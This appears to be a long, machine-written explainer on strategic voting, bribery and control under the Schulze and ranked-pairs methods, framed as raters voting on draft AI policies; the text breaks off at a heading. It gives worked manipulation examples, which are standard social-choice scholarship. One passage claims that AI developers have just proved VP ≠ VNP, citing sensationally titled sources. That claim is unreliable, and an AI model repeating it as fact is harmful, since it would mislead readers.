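# Strategic voting under Schulze and ranked pairs when AI developers put a few policies to a vote

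## How Schulze and ranked pairs choose a winner, and how raters can vote strategically

Strategic voting is casting a ballot that misstates one's preferences in order to get a better result. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, have known since the 1970s that practically every voting rule sometimes rewards it. Some of them have therefore looked for rules under which a profitable dishonest ballot may exist but is hard to find. The Schulze method and ranked pairs, two rules that pick a winner from ranked ballots, attracted interest because computer scientists proved that several ways of cheating them are NP-hard, meaning roughly that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting Are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton, 2012)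 then showed that these problems can be solved quickly when there are only a few candidates.

A vote on how an AI model should behave would probably have only a few policies to choose from. Suppose a developer has three to six draft policies, each specifying how the model should handle some class of requests, and asks a panel of raters to rank them. The raters might be paid annotators, stakeholders or members of the public. The list of drafts is the slate, and m is the number of policies on it. The developer announces the voting rule in advance, and some of the raters talk to one another before they vote.

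Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argued that developers should bring voting theory to decisions of this sort, whatever consultations they have held so far. They had two training methods in view. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. In constitutional AI, people write down principles and a second model applies them. Either way somebody has to decide whose judgments count and how to combine them when they conflict. To show that the choice of rule matters, the paper gives a small election with 23 voters and three options. Read as a vote on three draft policies, it looks like this:

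| Number of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three well-known rules give three different winners here. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs elects B.

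### The weighted majority graph

For Schulze and for ranked pairs alike, the developer first boils the ballots down to one number for each pair of policies. The margin of X over Y is the number of raters who prefer X to Y minus the number who prefer Y to X. A diagram with an arrow between every two policies, labelled with the margin, is the weighted majority graph. Neither rule uses anything else from the ballots. (Each arrow has a twin in the other direction with the sign reversed, so a margin of 3 for B over C is a margin of −3 for C over B.)

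In the example, 12 raters put A above B (the two groups with A first, plus the four who rank C, A, B) and 11 put B above A, so the margin of A over B is 1. B leads C by 13 to 10, a margin of 3. C leads A by 15 to 8, a margin of 7. All three margins are odd because the number of raters is odd and no one ranks two policies equally.

These margins form a cycle in which the panel prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, although no single rater has cyclic preferences. A policy that beats every other one head to head, called a Condorcet winner, wins under both rules. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) states that under Schulze such a policy is always the only winner. The two rules differ in how they break a cycle.

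### Schulze: compare the strongest paths

*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) builds on the idea that one policy can have indirect support over another. If the panel prefers B to C and C to A, that is some evidence for B over A, even if A narrowly leads B in the direct comparison. The procedure has four steps.

1. Take any path through the graph from X to Y that visits no policy twice. Its strength is the smallest margin along the way, so a path is as strong as its weakest link.
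2. For every ordered pair, find the strongest path from X to Y.
3. X beats Y if the strongest path from X to Y is stronger than the strongest path from Y to X.
4. Any policy that no other policy beats is a winner.

The quantity in the second step is P[X,Y], the maximum over all paths from X to Y of the minimum margin on the path. X beats Y when P[X,Y] > P[Y,X]. Schulze proved that this relation is transitive (if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z), so there is always at least one winner. A link's strength can also be measured in other ways, such as by the number of votes on the winning side, but the usual measures all give the same result when every rater ranks every policy without ties.

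With three policies there are only two paths between any pair, the direct arrow and the detour through the remaining policy:

| From and to | Direct margin | Detour | Strongest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | through C: smaller of −7 and −3 | 1 |
| B to A | −1 | through C: smaller of 3 and 7 | 3 |
| B to C | 3 | through A: smaller of −1 and −7 | 3 |
| C to B | −3 | through A: smaller of 7 and 1 | 1 |
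| C to A | 7 | through B: smaller of −3 and −1 | 7 |
| A to C | −7 | through B: smaller of 1 and 3 | 1 |

When each pair is compared by its strongest chains of head-to-head wins, B beats A and C by 3 to 1 each, and C beats A by 7 to 1. B wins, and the full order is B, C, A. A leads B by one vote head to head, but the chain from B through C to A is stronger because its weakest link is a three-vote lead.

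Finding a Schulze winner takes little computation. A standard shortest-path algorithm, adapted to find strongest paths, needs a number of steps proportional to m³, where m is the number of policies, plus the time to read the ballots. For six policies, m³ is 216. In October 2026, Schulze counted more than 200 organisations using the method, with over four million members in total. He also lists Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements a divided group might accept, among the decision systems that use it.

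### Ranked pairs: lock in the largest margins first

Ranked pairs, devised by the economist Nicolaus Tideman, is less common in practice than Schulze but easier to describe. *The River Method* (2025) describes a procedure that starts with an empty diagram and goes through the positive margins from largest to smallest. It adds the arrow for each margin unless that arrow would close a cycle with arrows already in the diagram. The policy with no arrow pointing at it at the end wins.

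On the 23 ballots, the developer first adds C over A (margin 7), then B over C (margin 3). The developer leaves out the last arrow, A over B (margin 1), because it would complete a cycle. The resulting ranking is B over C over A, so B wins again.

When three policies form a circle and no margins are tied, Schulze and ranked pairs choose the same winner because both in effect delete the weakest link. With four or more policies, they can choose different winners. Hemaspaandra and colleagues work through an election that David Parkes and Lirong Xia devised, with candidates numbered 1 to 4. From strongest to weakest, the arrows are 3 over 2, 2 over 1, 4 over 1, 1 over 3, 4 over 2 and 3 over 4. Ranked pairs discards the arrow from 1 to 3 because it has already placed 3 above 2 and 2 above 1. No other arrow points at 3, so 3 wins. Schulze keeps the arrow from 1 to 3, so 4 can reach 3 through 1.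 Every path back to 4 has to use the weakest arrow, from 3 to 4, so 4 wins.

Ranked pairs needs a rule for ties, because two arrows may carry the same margin and the order in which the developer takes them can change the winner. Hemaspaandra and colleagues treat a fixed tie-breaking order, which the developer must be able to compute quickly, as part of the definition of ranked pairs. The developer could instead name every policy that would win under some way of breaking the ties. That version treats the policies evenly and is hard to manipulate, but *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (2021) points out that just computing its winners is NP-complete.

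### Two raters change the result

The two raters whose honest ranking is C, B, A get their second choice, B. Suppose they agree to report C, A, B instead, which puts B below A, the policy they like least.

C is still first on their ballots, so its comparisons with the other two policies don't change. B still leads C by 3, and C still leads A by 7. Only the result between A and B changes, from 12–11 to 14–9, which raises the margin from 1 to 5.

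| Margin | Honest ballots | After the two raters switch |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | 7 | 7 |
| A over B | 1 | 5 |
| B over C | 3 | 3 |
| Winner under both rules | B | C |

B over C is now the weakest win in the circle. Under ranked pairs, the developer adds C over A, then A over B, and has to skip B over C, which gives the order C, A, B. Under Schulze, the strongest path from C to B runs through A and has strength 5, the smaller of 7 and 5, while the strongest path from B to C is the direct arrow, with strength 3. C also beats A, with a path of strength 7 against 3. C wins under both rules, so the two raters get their first choice.

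The two raters needed only to know roughly how the other 21 would vote and to coordinate their own ballots. If just one of them switches, A leads B by 3 and B leads C by 3. Schulze then returns B and C as joint winners, and under ranked pairs the winner depends on the tie-breaking order.

The nine raters who rank B, C, A lose the most and cannot prevent it. They already rank B first, so no change to their ballots can strengthen B against A or C. They could retaliate by ranking C last, which would weaken C's lead over A but risk electing A, their last choice. The four raters who rank A, B, C also prefer B to C, and they can respond effectively. If two of them report B, A, C, the margin of A over B falls back to 1 and B wins. The original scheme therefore works only if those four do not anticipate it.

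A developer who publishes the whole collective ranking would also be misled about the runner-up, because two ballots from people who like policy A least move it from last place to second.

### Why no rule removes the possibility

One might hope for a better rule under which honesty always pays. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that with three or more options there is no acceptable one. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state their theorem for rules that always return exactly one winner from at least three options and that accept every possible ranking as a ballot. Any such rule has at least one of three properties:

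- it is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter's favourite always wins;
- it is imposing, meaning that some option cannot win whatever the ballots;
- it is manipulable, meaning that in some situation a voter does better by misreporting.

With a tie-breaking order, Schulze always returns one winner, and the theorem then applies to both rules. Neither rule has a dictator, since a large enough majority can outvote any one rater, and any policy can win, since one that every rater ranks first is a Condorcet winner. Both rules must therefore be manipulable, meaning that in at least one situation a lone rater gains from a false ballot. The theorem does not establish how often such situations come up.

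A developer can remove the incentive to lie by putting only two policies to a majority vote, but then most of the choice has already been made in drafting them. Another option is available when preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that the policies lie along a line, perhaps from most permissive to most restrictive, and every rater likes a policy less the further it lies from that rater's favourite. The developer can then pick the median rater's favourite, and no rater gains by lying. But preferences may not have this shape. With three policies, it requires that no rater rank the middle one last, and in the example each of A, B and C comes last on some rater's ballot. Conitzer and Walsh observe that rejecting ballots that don't fit would simply force the raters who cast them to misreport their preferences.

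The developer could also draw one ballot at random and adopt its first choice, so that no rater can gain by voting dishonestly. Gibbard showed in 1977 that every randomised rule with this property is a lottery over rules that at most one voter can influence and rules under which at most two options can ever win. Few developers would want to defend a model specification chosen by lottery.

Conitzer and Walsh use "manipulation" as a technical term for strategic voting and do not assume that it is wrong, but they list several drawbacks. A widely liked option can lose because everyone expects it to lose. The organiser never learns how popular the options really were. Voters with less information end up with less influence, and everybody puts effort into tactics that could have gone into something useful. The loss of information seems especially awkward for an AI developer, who presumably holds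 the vote to find out what people want from the model.

### The manipulation problem

Even if manipulation is always possible in principle, raters may be unable to work out how to do it, which would help protect the vote. Computer scientists study this difficulty by stating manipulation as a yes-or-no problem with an exact input. In the version that Hemaspaandra and colleagues use, the input consists of the slate, the ballots of all the honest raters, a number k of blank ballots that belong to the coalition, and a target policy p. The constructive question is whether the coalition can fill in its k ballots so that p wins, and the destructive question is whether it can fill them in so that p does not win. When k is greater than 1, researchers call this coalitional manipulation.

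The example is a case of this with 21 honest ballots, k = 2 and C as the target. Three policies can be ranked in six ways, so two raters can submit 21 different pairs of ballots, ignoring who cast which. Exactly two of these pairs make C the sole winner: both raters report C, A, B, or one reports C, A, B and the other reports A, C, B.

The definition doesn't include the coalition's true preferences, so honest ballots that happen to elect p also count as a successful manipulation. The coalition also sees every other ballot before it votes, which real raters could rarely do. One also has to specify whether "wins" includes a shared win. Hemaspaandra and colleagues count a shared win as a success, and on that reading a single C, B, A rater can succeed under Schulze by forcing the tie between B and C.

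Two related problems, bribery and control, involve more forceful interference. In bribery, someone changes up to a given number of other people's ballots. In control, someone changes the slate or the electorate, for example by adding a spoiler policy or removing raters.

### NP-hardness, and what changes when the slate is short

Computer scientists call a problem easy, or "in P", if some algorithm solves every case in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is in NP if every case whose answer is yes has evidence that an algorithm can check that quickly. Manipulation under Schulze and ranked pairs is in NP because the evidence is a set of filled-in ballots, which can be checked by running the count. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of those problems. A problem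 that is both in NP and NP-hard is NP-complete.

No such algorithm exists unless P equals NP. That question was still open in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that most computer scientists expect the two to differ. Anthropic and OpenAI had each just proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026) recalled in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that specialists had regarded this result as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

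Manipulating ranked pairs is NP-hard, and so is bribery under Schulze, although plain manipulation under Schulze is in P. These hardness results describe the worst case over inputs of every size, and a larger input here can mean more raters, more policies or both. Input size barely distinguishes an election with 10,000 raters and four policies from one with 100 raters and 400 policies, because the two files are about equally long. Theorists therefore treat one feature of the input as a "parameter", here the number of policies m, and study how the running time depends on it.

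Two kinds of complexity result favor the manipulator. The weaker one places a problem in XP, which means that for each fixed number of policies m there is a polynomial-time algorithm, though its exponent may rise with m. Manipulation of both rules is in XP because exhaustive search is such an algorithm. There are m! possible rankings, and Conitzer and Walsh point out that for a fixed m, the number of different ways k interchangeable raters can vote is a polynomial in k. The degree of this polynomial is m! − 1, which is 5 for three policies and 23 for four, so this sort of algorithm can quickly become useless as m grows.

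A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, if an algorithm solves it in time f(m) multiplied by a fixed power of the input size, so a longer slate may raise f(m) but not the exponent. Every FPT problem is in XP, but FPT is a much stronger property.

Two invented running times show the difference. Let n be the number of raters. One algorithm takes n^m steps, the pattern that XP allows, and another takes 2^m · n² steps, which is of the FPT form. With 1,000 raters and a computer that performs a billion steps per second, they compare as follows:

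| Policies (m) | n^m steps | Time | 2^m · n² steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁹ | 1 second | 8 million | 0.008 seconds |
| 4 | 10¹² | 17 minutes | 16 million | 0.016 seconds |
| 5 | 10¹⁵ | 12 days | 32 million | 0.032 seconds |
| 6 | 10¹⁸ | 32 years | 64 million | 0.064 seconds |

Doubling the panel to 2,000 raters multiplies the six-policy time on the left by 64, to about 2,000 years, and the one on the right by four, to about a quarter of a second.

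However, this contrast depends on the size of the panel. With the 23 raters of the example and six policies, n^m is about 148 million, and the slower algorithm finishes in roughly a seventh of a second. The factor 2^m is also a favorable example, because the definition of FPT allows f(m) to be any computable function, including one so large that the algorithm could not finish with four policies. Membership in FPT therefore limits how fast the work grows as raters join the panel, but not how large f(m) is for a given number of policies.

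## The case for relying on NP-hardness

Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that a profitable false ballot sometimes exists, but not that a voter can find it. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) used this distinction to defend voting in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*. They looked for a rule that was "easy to use but hard to abuse", under which even a voter who knew all the other ballots would need an impractical amount of computing to find a profitable false one.

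Many familiar rules fail this test. A voter who wants a certain candidate to win can put that candidate first, then fill each lower place with any remaining candidate who would not overtake the favourite from there, stopping if there is none. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that this greedy procedure finds a successful ballot whenever one exists under plurality voting, the Borda count and two rules based on head-to-head contests, Copeland and maximin.

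In the 23-rater election, for instance, C wins the Borda count by one point over B, and any of the nine raters who rank B, C, A can find a better ballot with a few additions. On the other 22 ballots, C has 24 points, B has 22 and A has 20. Putting B first brings B to 24. Putting C second would bring C to 25, ahead of B, so the rater puts A second, which brings A to 21, and C last, which leaves C at 24. The ballot B, A, C therefore lifts B into a tie for first place.

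Second-order Copeland passed the test. Ordinary Copeland scores each candidate by head-to-head wins minus losses. The second-order version breaks ties by adding up the scores of the opponents each tied candidate has beaten, and chess federations have used close variants of it in tournaments. The greedy procedure fails for this rule because moving one candidate up the ballot can also raise the tie-break score of a rival who beat that candidate. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a single voter can make a given candidate win under this rule is NP-complete, although counting the votes is easy.

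### The original replies to objections

In their 1989 paper, Bartholdi and colleagues answered several objections that people still raise. One is that the problem is artificial because nobody knows all the other ballots. They replied that anyone who wants to protect a vote should make the most conservative assumption, that the manipulator has full information. This seems right, because a rule that is hard to exploit with perfect knowledge gives more assurance than one that is safe only while the raters keep their ballots secret.

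Another objection is that NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so perhaps only a few elections are hard to manipulate. They agreed, but pointed out that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is also a worst-case result, since it establishes only that some elections are manipulable. Their own theorem, they wrote, is "weak exactly where" that one is weak. This is a good answer to somebody whose only reason for worry is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but it is less useful to a developer who can see that a particular vote is open to manipulation, as the 23-rater vote is.

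They also compared voting with cryptography, where a message should be easy for the intended recipient to read and difficult for everyone else. They admitted that the comparison is imperfect, because a cryptographer wants a code that is dependably hard to break and they had proved only that their rule is hard to manipulate in the worst case. They thought a stronger result was beyond the complexity theory of the time, so they appealed to the practical experience that NP-hard problems had been difficult to solve.

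They also conceded that effective rules of thumb for manipulating elections would make the idea less useful in practice, and that real elections might be small enough that exponentially growing work deters nobody. They pointed out that with few candidates, exhaustive search works against any rule whose winner is easy to compute. With six policies, a lone rater can test every possible ranking in 720 counts.

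### Ranked pairs is NP-hard to manipulate even for one rater

Second-order Copeland is unlikely to be chosen for a vote on AI policies, but the argument became relevant to the two rules considered here in 2009, when Xia, Zuckerman and colleagues proved that manipulating ranked pairs is NP-complete even for a single manipulator. They also showed that an optimisation version of the problem is extremely hard even to approximate. The full construction is in an earlier workshop version by Xia, Conitzer and colleagues, *Complexity of unweighted coalitional manipulation under some common voting rules*.

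To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one shows how to translate every case of a known hard problem into it. The known problem here is 3SAT. Its input is a list of clauses such as "x or not-y or z", and the question is whether one can set the variables to true or false so that every clause holds. Xia and colleagues turned each such list into an election in which one rater has yet to vote and wants a policy c to win. The election contains these policies:

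- the target c;
- for each variable x, a policy "x" and a policy "not-x", with x ahead by 20;
- for each clause, a policy Q that c leads by 30 and a policy Q′ that leads c by 20;
- for each place where a variable occurs in a clause, two connecting policies.

Only the policies Q′ beat c head to head. Ranked pairs adds arrows from the largest margin to the smallest and skips any arrow that would close a cycle. So c can win only if, for every clause, a chain of arrows from c to Q′ is already in place when the arrow from Q′ to c comes up.

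For a clause that contains x, such a chain runs from c through Q and a connecting policy to x, then to not-x, and through the other connecting policy to Q′. Every link has a margin of 30 except the one from x to not-x, which has 20. The last rater can change each margin by only 1. Ranking c first reduces the lead of Q′ over c to 19. Ranking x above not-x raises the weak link to 21, so the chain is complete before the developer reaches the arrow from Q′ to c, and the developer skips that arrow. Ranking not-x above x lowers the weak link to 19, so it no longer comes before the arrow from Q′ to c.

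The rater's order for x and not-x therefore works as a truth value. In a clause that contains not-x, the weak link lies between the two connecting policies instead. Once the arrow from x to not-x is in the diagram, that link would close a cycle, so the rater cannot treat x as true in one clause and false in another. The rater has a ballot that elects c exactly when some setting of the variables satisfies all the clauses. Xia and colleagues used slightly different margins to prove the same for a coalition of any fixed size.

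With q variables and t clauses, the election has 1 + 2q + 8t policies, so a single clause with three different variables needs 15. A list with 20 variables and 80 clauses needs 681, yet a computer can settle a list of that size by trying about a million combinations of truth values. The 1989 construction for second-order Copeland needs even more, about 32 candidates per clause. Neither proof applies to a slate of three to six policies, which is too short to encode even one such clause.

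### The claim concerns ranked pairs with a fixed tie-break

The argument works only if counting the votes is easy, which depends on how the developer handles equal margins. If only one of the two C, B, A raters switches, there is a tie. C then wins if A over B is taken first, and B wins if B over C is taken first. Tideman's original version of ranked pairs names every possible winner, so it returns both B and C.

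Brill and Fischer, in *The Price of Neutrality for the Ranked Pairs Method*, proved that deciding whether a given policy wins under some tie-breaking order is NP-complete. Finding one such policy is easy, since the developer can break the ties in any order and run the count. Ruling a policy out is hard because the number of possible tie-breaking orders grows exponentially. Their proof starts from a satisfiability problem and uses four policies per variable, one per clause and one more, for a total of 12 in the example they draw.

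Manipulating this version is also NP-hard, because even a coalition with no members faces an NP-complete problem in finding out whether its favourite has won. The developer faces the same problem in finding the winner, so this hardness is not a useful safeguard. The case for relying on NP-hardness therefore has to rest on the version with a fixed tie-breaking order, whose winner is easy to compute. Brill and Fischer report that, according to Xia, the 2009 proof covers both versions.

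A fixed order favours some policies over others whenever margins are equal. Brill and Fischer discuss a remedy that would suit a panel of raters. Before the count, the developer draws one rater at random and uses that rater's ranking to order the tied pairs. The winner is still easy to compute, and no policy or rater has an advantage before the draw. Brill and Fischer also expect few ties when voters greatly outnumber candidates, as they usually would with hundreds of raters ranking a handful of drafts.

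### The recommendation to adopt ranked pairs

Parkes and Xia's 2012 paper, *A Complexity-of-Strategic-Behavior Comparison between Schulze's Rule and Ranked Pairs*, turned these separate results into practical advice. They began with seven properties that theorists usually want in a voting rule. Schulze and ranked pairs were the only rules they knew of that satisfied all seven. The properties include electing a Condorcet winner whenever there is one, never harming a candidate by ranking it higher, and not letting near-copies of a candidate change the result. The last property matters when a developer's slate contains two drafts that differ by a sentence. Because these properties barely distinguished the two rules, Parkes and Xia looked for a computational difference.

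Ranked pairs is NP-hard to attack by manipulation, by bribery, or by adding or deleting candidates or voters, whether the aim is to make a candidate win (constructive) or to keep one from winning (destructive). As far as was known when this was proved, no other rule whose winner is easy to compute had such a record. Copeland, for example, is easy to attack destructively by adding or deleting candidates, and plurality is easy to attack by adding or deleting voters.

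Schulze did less well, and some of its cases remained open. Maushagen, Niclaus and colleagues (2024) have since updated the results in *Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections*.

| Attack | Aim | Ranked pairs | Schulze in 2012 | Schulze in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Elect a policy | NP-hard | Easy for one rater, open for coalitions | Easy |
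| Manipulation | Block a policy | NP-hard | Easy | Easy |
| Bribery | Either | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Adding or deleting raters | Either | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Adding policies | Elect a policy | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Adding policies | Block a policy | NP-hard | Open | Open |
| Deleting policies | Elect a policy | NP-hard | Open | NP-hard |
| Deleting policies | Block a policy | NP-hard | Open | Easy if blocking rules out a shared win |

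In their 2012 paper, Parkes and Xia concluded that "there seems to be good support to adopt ranked pairs in practical applications". The main objection came from a 2008 result by Xia and Vincent Conitzer, who showed that under a broad class of rules, including ranked pairs and Schulze, manipulators can usually tell whether they will succeed from the size of their coalition alone. Parkes and Xia replied that "having a worst-case barrier is better than no barrier", and that nobody had yet carried out such an average-case analysis for bribery or control.

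This claim is more modest than the comparison with cryptography, and easier to defend. Parkes and Xia compare two rules of similar merit and treat hardness as a reason to prefer one of them. Nobody has to accept a worse rule for the sake of security, so even a little protection would count in favour of ranked pairs. Hemaspaandra and colleagues, who went on to show that the hardness is fragile when there are few candidates, still called the conclusion reasonable given what Parkes and Xia had found.

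The reply assumes that the barrier exists to some degree in real elections. A developer who adopts ranked pairs for a vote on four policies gets the benefit only if that vote is harder to manipulate under ranked pairs than under Schulze.

### Why the argument never covered manipulation of Schulze

Anyone who relies on NP-hardness to prevent strategic voting has to choose ranked pairs over Schulze, because manipulating Schulze is computationally easy however many policies are on the ballot. Researchers established this in stages between 2012 and 2018.

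Parkes and Xia dealt with a single manipulator who wants a policy to be the sole winner. One ballot moves every margin by exactly 1, up or down, so it can change the difference between two path strengths by at most 2. The margins are either all odd or all even, so a policy whose strongest path is weaker than its rival's is behind by at least 2, and one ballot can bring it level but not ahead. A lone rater can therefore make a policy the sole winner only if it is already a joint winner on the other ballots.

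In that case a suitable ballot always exists, and Markus Schulze had already described how to construct it. The rater puts the target first and ranks every other policy below the one that precedes it on a strongest path from the target. If two policies have paths of different strength back to the target, the rater ranks the one with the stronger path higher.

In the 23-rater example, the two raters who elect C illustrate both steps. On the other 21 ballots, the strongest path from B to C has strength 5 and the strongest path from C to B has strength 3. The first ballot ranking C, A, B brings both to 4, so B and C tie, and the second makes C the sole winner.

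Parkes and Xia also solved the destructive problem for coalitions of any size. With the path strengths P taken from the honest ballots, a coalition of M raters can prevent c from being the sole winner exactly when some rival d satisfies

P[d,c] ≥ P[c,d] − 2M.

One direction holds because M ballots can close a gap of at most 2M. For the other, Parkes and Xia gave an algorithm that finds a rival who can catch up with c and constructs a ballot for every coalition member to cast. On the 21 ballots, B leads both A and C by 5 to 3, a gap of 2, so one rater can deny B an outright win.

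Constructive manipulation by two or more raters was harder, because the target may have to overtake several rivals at once. Parkes and Xia gave a four-candidate election in which two manipulators could lift their candidate above either of two rivals but not both, because they had to strengthen a particular arrow to overtake one and weaken it to overtake the other. It was not obvious how to detect such conflicts quickly in a large election.

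*Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2013) gives an algorithm for finding whether a coalition can make its target win. For each rival x, the algorithm keeps an upper limit on how strong a path from x to the target can be if the target is to win. The limit starts at the honest path strength plus the size of the coalition. The algorithm lowers it whenever the target could not match a path that strong, and lowering one limit may force others down. If the limit for some rival falls below the strength that the rival keeps even when the whole coalition votes against it, no set of ballots works. Otherwise, the algorithm produces a successful ballot with the target first and the rivals in descending order of their limits.

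Manipulation algorithms also have a benign use. An organiser who is still collecting ballots can run one to check whether the outstanding ballots could change the outcome. Gaspers and colleagues point out that the organiser can stop collecting once the outcome is settled.

Their algorithm lowers some limits in steps of 2, so its running time depends on the size of the margins. This isn't a problem when every rater counts once, but weighted votes can make the margins very large. In *A Note on the Complexity of Manipulating Weighted Schulze Voting*, Müller and Kosub (2018) replaced the slow step with one that moves a limit straight to its new value. Once the developer's margins are known, the number of steps grows at most in proportion to m⁵, regardless of the weights or the coalition's size. For six policies, m⁵ is 7,776. They also noted that Parkes and Xia's destructive algorithm carries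 over to weighted votes, which settled the remaining questions about manipulating Schulze.

### One ballot is enough for the whole coalition

These algorithms look for one ballot for all the manipulators to cast, rather than a separate one for each. Gaspers and colleagues justified this by proving that, when a shared win counts as success, any coalition that can make a policy a winner can do so with every member casting the same ballot.

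The proof starts from any set of coalition ballots under which the target c wins, and builds the common ballot from them.

1. Begin with c and repeatedly add the strongest arrow that leads from a policy already reached to one not yet reached. The result is a tree that contains a strongest path from c to every other policy.
2. Put c at the top of the new ballot.
3. Among the policies not yet on the ballot, take the one with the strongest path back to c. Add the policies on its branch of the tree that are still missing, in the order in which they occur on the branch.
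4. Repeat until the ballot is complete, and have every member of the coalition cast it.

Every coalition member now supports every arrow in the tree, so the paths from c to the other policies are at least as strong as before. Gaspers and colleagues show that no path back to c is stronger than the strongest one under the original ballots. Since c was unbeaten before, it remains unbeaten.

In the worked example, four manipulators with a combined weight of 20 want c to win among five candidates. Three of them rank the candidates c, e, d, b, a, and the fourth ranks them c, a, e, d, b. This leaves c tied for first with three others. The procedure gives all four manipulators the same ballot (c, e, d, a, b), and c is still among the winners.

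With three policies, the lemma means that a coalition of any size has to consider only six rankings. Without it, two raters would have 21 pairs of ballots to check. The lemma also makes a coalition easier to organise, because one member can do the calculation and send everyone else the same ranking.

Müller and Kosub proved that the lemma also holds when a coalition wants its policy to be the only winner. Whenever the coalition can achieve this under Schulze, their algorithm produces one ballot that works for all the members. In the 23-rater election, for example, C wins alone when both raters report C, A, B. For some years before the proof, researchers believed that the lemma failed for sole winners. Menton and Singh (2012), in *Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting*, described the structure of an election in which two manipulators supposedly had to vote differently to avoid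 a tie, but did not give a full set of margins. Hemaspaandra and colleagues repeated the claim and called the identical-ballot insight "potentially fragile".

The lemma fails for some other rules. Maximin, which also works from head-to-head results, elects the policy whose worst result is the least bad. Xia and colleagues proved that manipulating maximin is NP-hard for two or more raters, using elections in which the coalition succeeds only if its members don't all submit the same ranking. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that identical ballots are enough under ranked pairs when there are up to four policies.

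### What stays hard under Schulze

Parkes and Xia showed that bribery remains NP-hard under Schulze for both aims, because a briber has to choose whose ballots to change as well as what to put on them. Their proof applies only when the number of bribes grows with the election. If a briber can change only a fixed number of ballots and wants to block a policy, the problem can be solved in polynomial time by trying every group of that size and running the manipulation algorithm on each. With 23 raters and two bribes, there are 253 groups to try. Under ranked pairs with certain tie-breaking orders, by contrast, bribery is NP-hard even when the briber can change only one ballot.

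Control is often hard too. Of the 22 kinds that researchers usually study, which include splitting the candidates or the voters into groups for a preliminary round, Hemaspaandra and colleagues count 15 as NP-hard under Schulze. An organiser might well use some of the exceptions. For example, Menton and Singh found that it is computationally easy to work out how to block a candidate by dividing the candidates for a preliminary round.

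Maushagen and colleagues found an error in Menton and Singh's published proof that it is NP-hard to make a candidate win under Schulze by deleting other candidates. Their counterexample is a satisfiable pair of clauses that the proof converts into an election where no permitted deletion makes the candidate win. They repaired the proof by changing the votes in the construction, so the result still holds.

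Parkes and Xia's proof for adding candidates, which covers both rules, shows the problem an organiser would have to solve. Suppose that each other policy on the current slate leads the target, p, by 4. The organiser has a stock of further drafts. p leads each draft by 6, and each draft leads exactly three policies on the slate by 6. Adding a draft therefore gives p a path of strength 6 to those three policies, which outweighs their direct lead of 4. If the slate has q policies besides p and the organiser may add only q/3 drafts, p wins exactly when the added drafts cover each of the q policies once. Finding such a selection is exact cover by 3-sets, a standard NP-complete problem.

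Maushagen and colleagues suggest that hardness of this kind "may deter the attacker from spending resources on this task". In a vote on AI policies, the developer is best placed to exercise control, because it drafts the slate and recruits the panel. The hardness would then have to protect raters from the participant with the most computing power. In the formal problem, the attacker knows how voters would rank every candidate, whereas the developer does not know how the raters would rank drafts they have not yet seen. A pilot survey could supply much of that information. The remaining calculation would be short, because with three policies besides p on the slate, the developer needs one suitable draft and can test its stock of drafts one by one.

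## The case that a short slate removes the hardness

The proof that ranked pairs is hard to manipulate needs 15 policies to encode even one clause, so it does not cover a slate of three to six. Hemaspaandra and colleagues showed that such a slate is not hard for some other reason either, in the sense complexity theorists care about. They called the resistance of both rules "quite fragile" and showed that bribery and all the standard kinds of control under both rules, and manipulation under ranked pairs, are fixed-parameter tractable in the number of policies. If they are right, Parkes and Xia's reason for preferring ranked pairs to Schulze does not apply to a developer with a short slate.

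### Trying every combination of ballots

A simpler argument had already shown that short slates are easy to manipulate. In 2002 Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, observed that a coalition can just try everything, and in 2007 Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang, in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, put a number on it. Each of the m! rankings gets between 0 and k of the coalition's k ballots, so there are at most

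(k + 1)^(m!)

combinations. This is the exhaustive search that puts manipulation in XP. The bound is generous because it ignores the fact that the ballots must add up to k. For two raters and three policies it gives 729 instead of 21.

The argument requires only that the rule treat all raters alike and that its winner be easy to compute, so it covers ranked pairs, Schulze, the Borda count and instant runoff. It even covers Tideman's original version of ranked pairs, because three policies form only three pairs and the developer can try all six orderings of them.

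Conitzer and colleagues concluded that hardness results that assume an unlimited number of candidates "lose relevance" when there are few. They were considering software agents as voters, and pointed out that once an expert has written a manipulation program, any number of agents can copy it. Human raters could share such a program just as easily.

However, ten raters ranking four policies can already produce about 93 million combinations of ballots. The argument also depends on how the input lists the ballots. If a file has one line per ranking, with the number of raters who cast it, the size of a billion-rater coalition takes only ten digits to write. The number of combinations is then no longer polynomial in the length of the file, even for three policies. Hemaspaandra and colleagues wanted algorithms that avoid both problems.

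### Why one integer program is not enough

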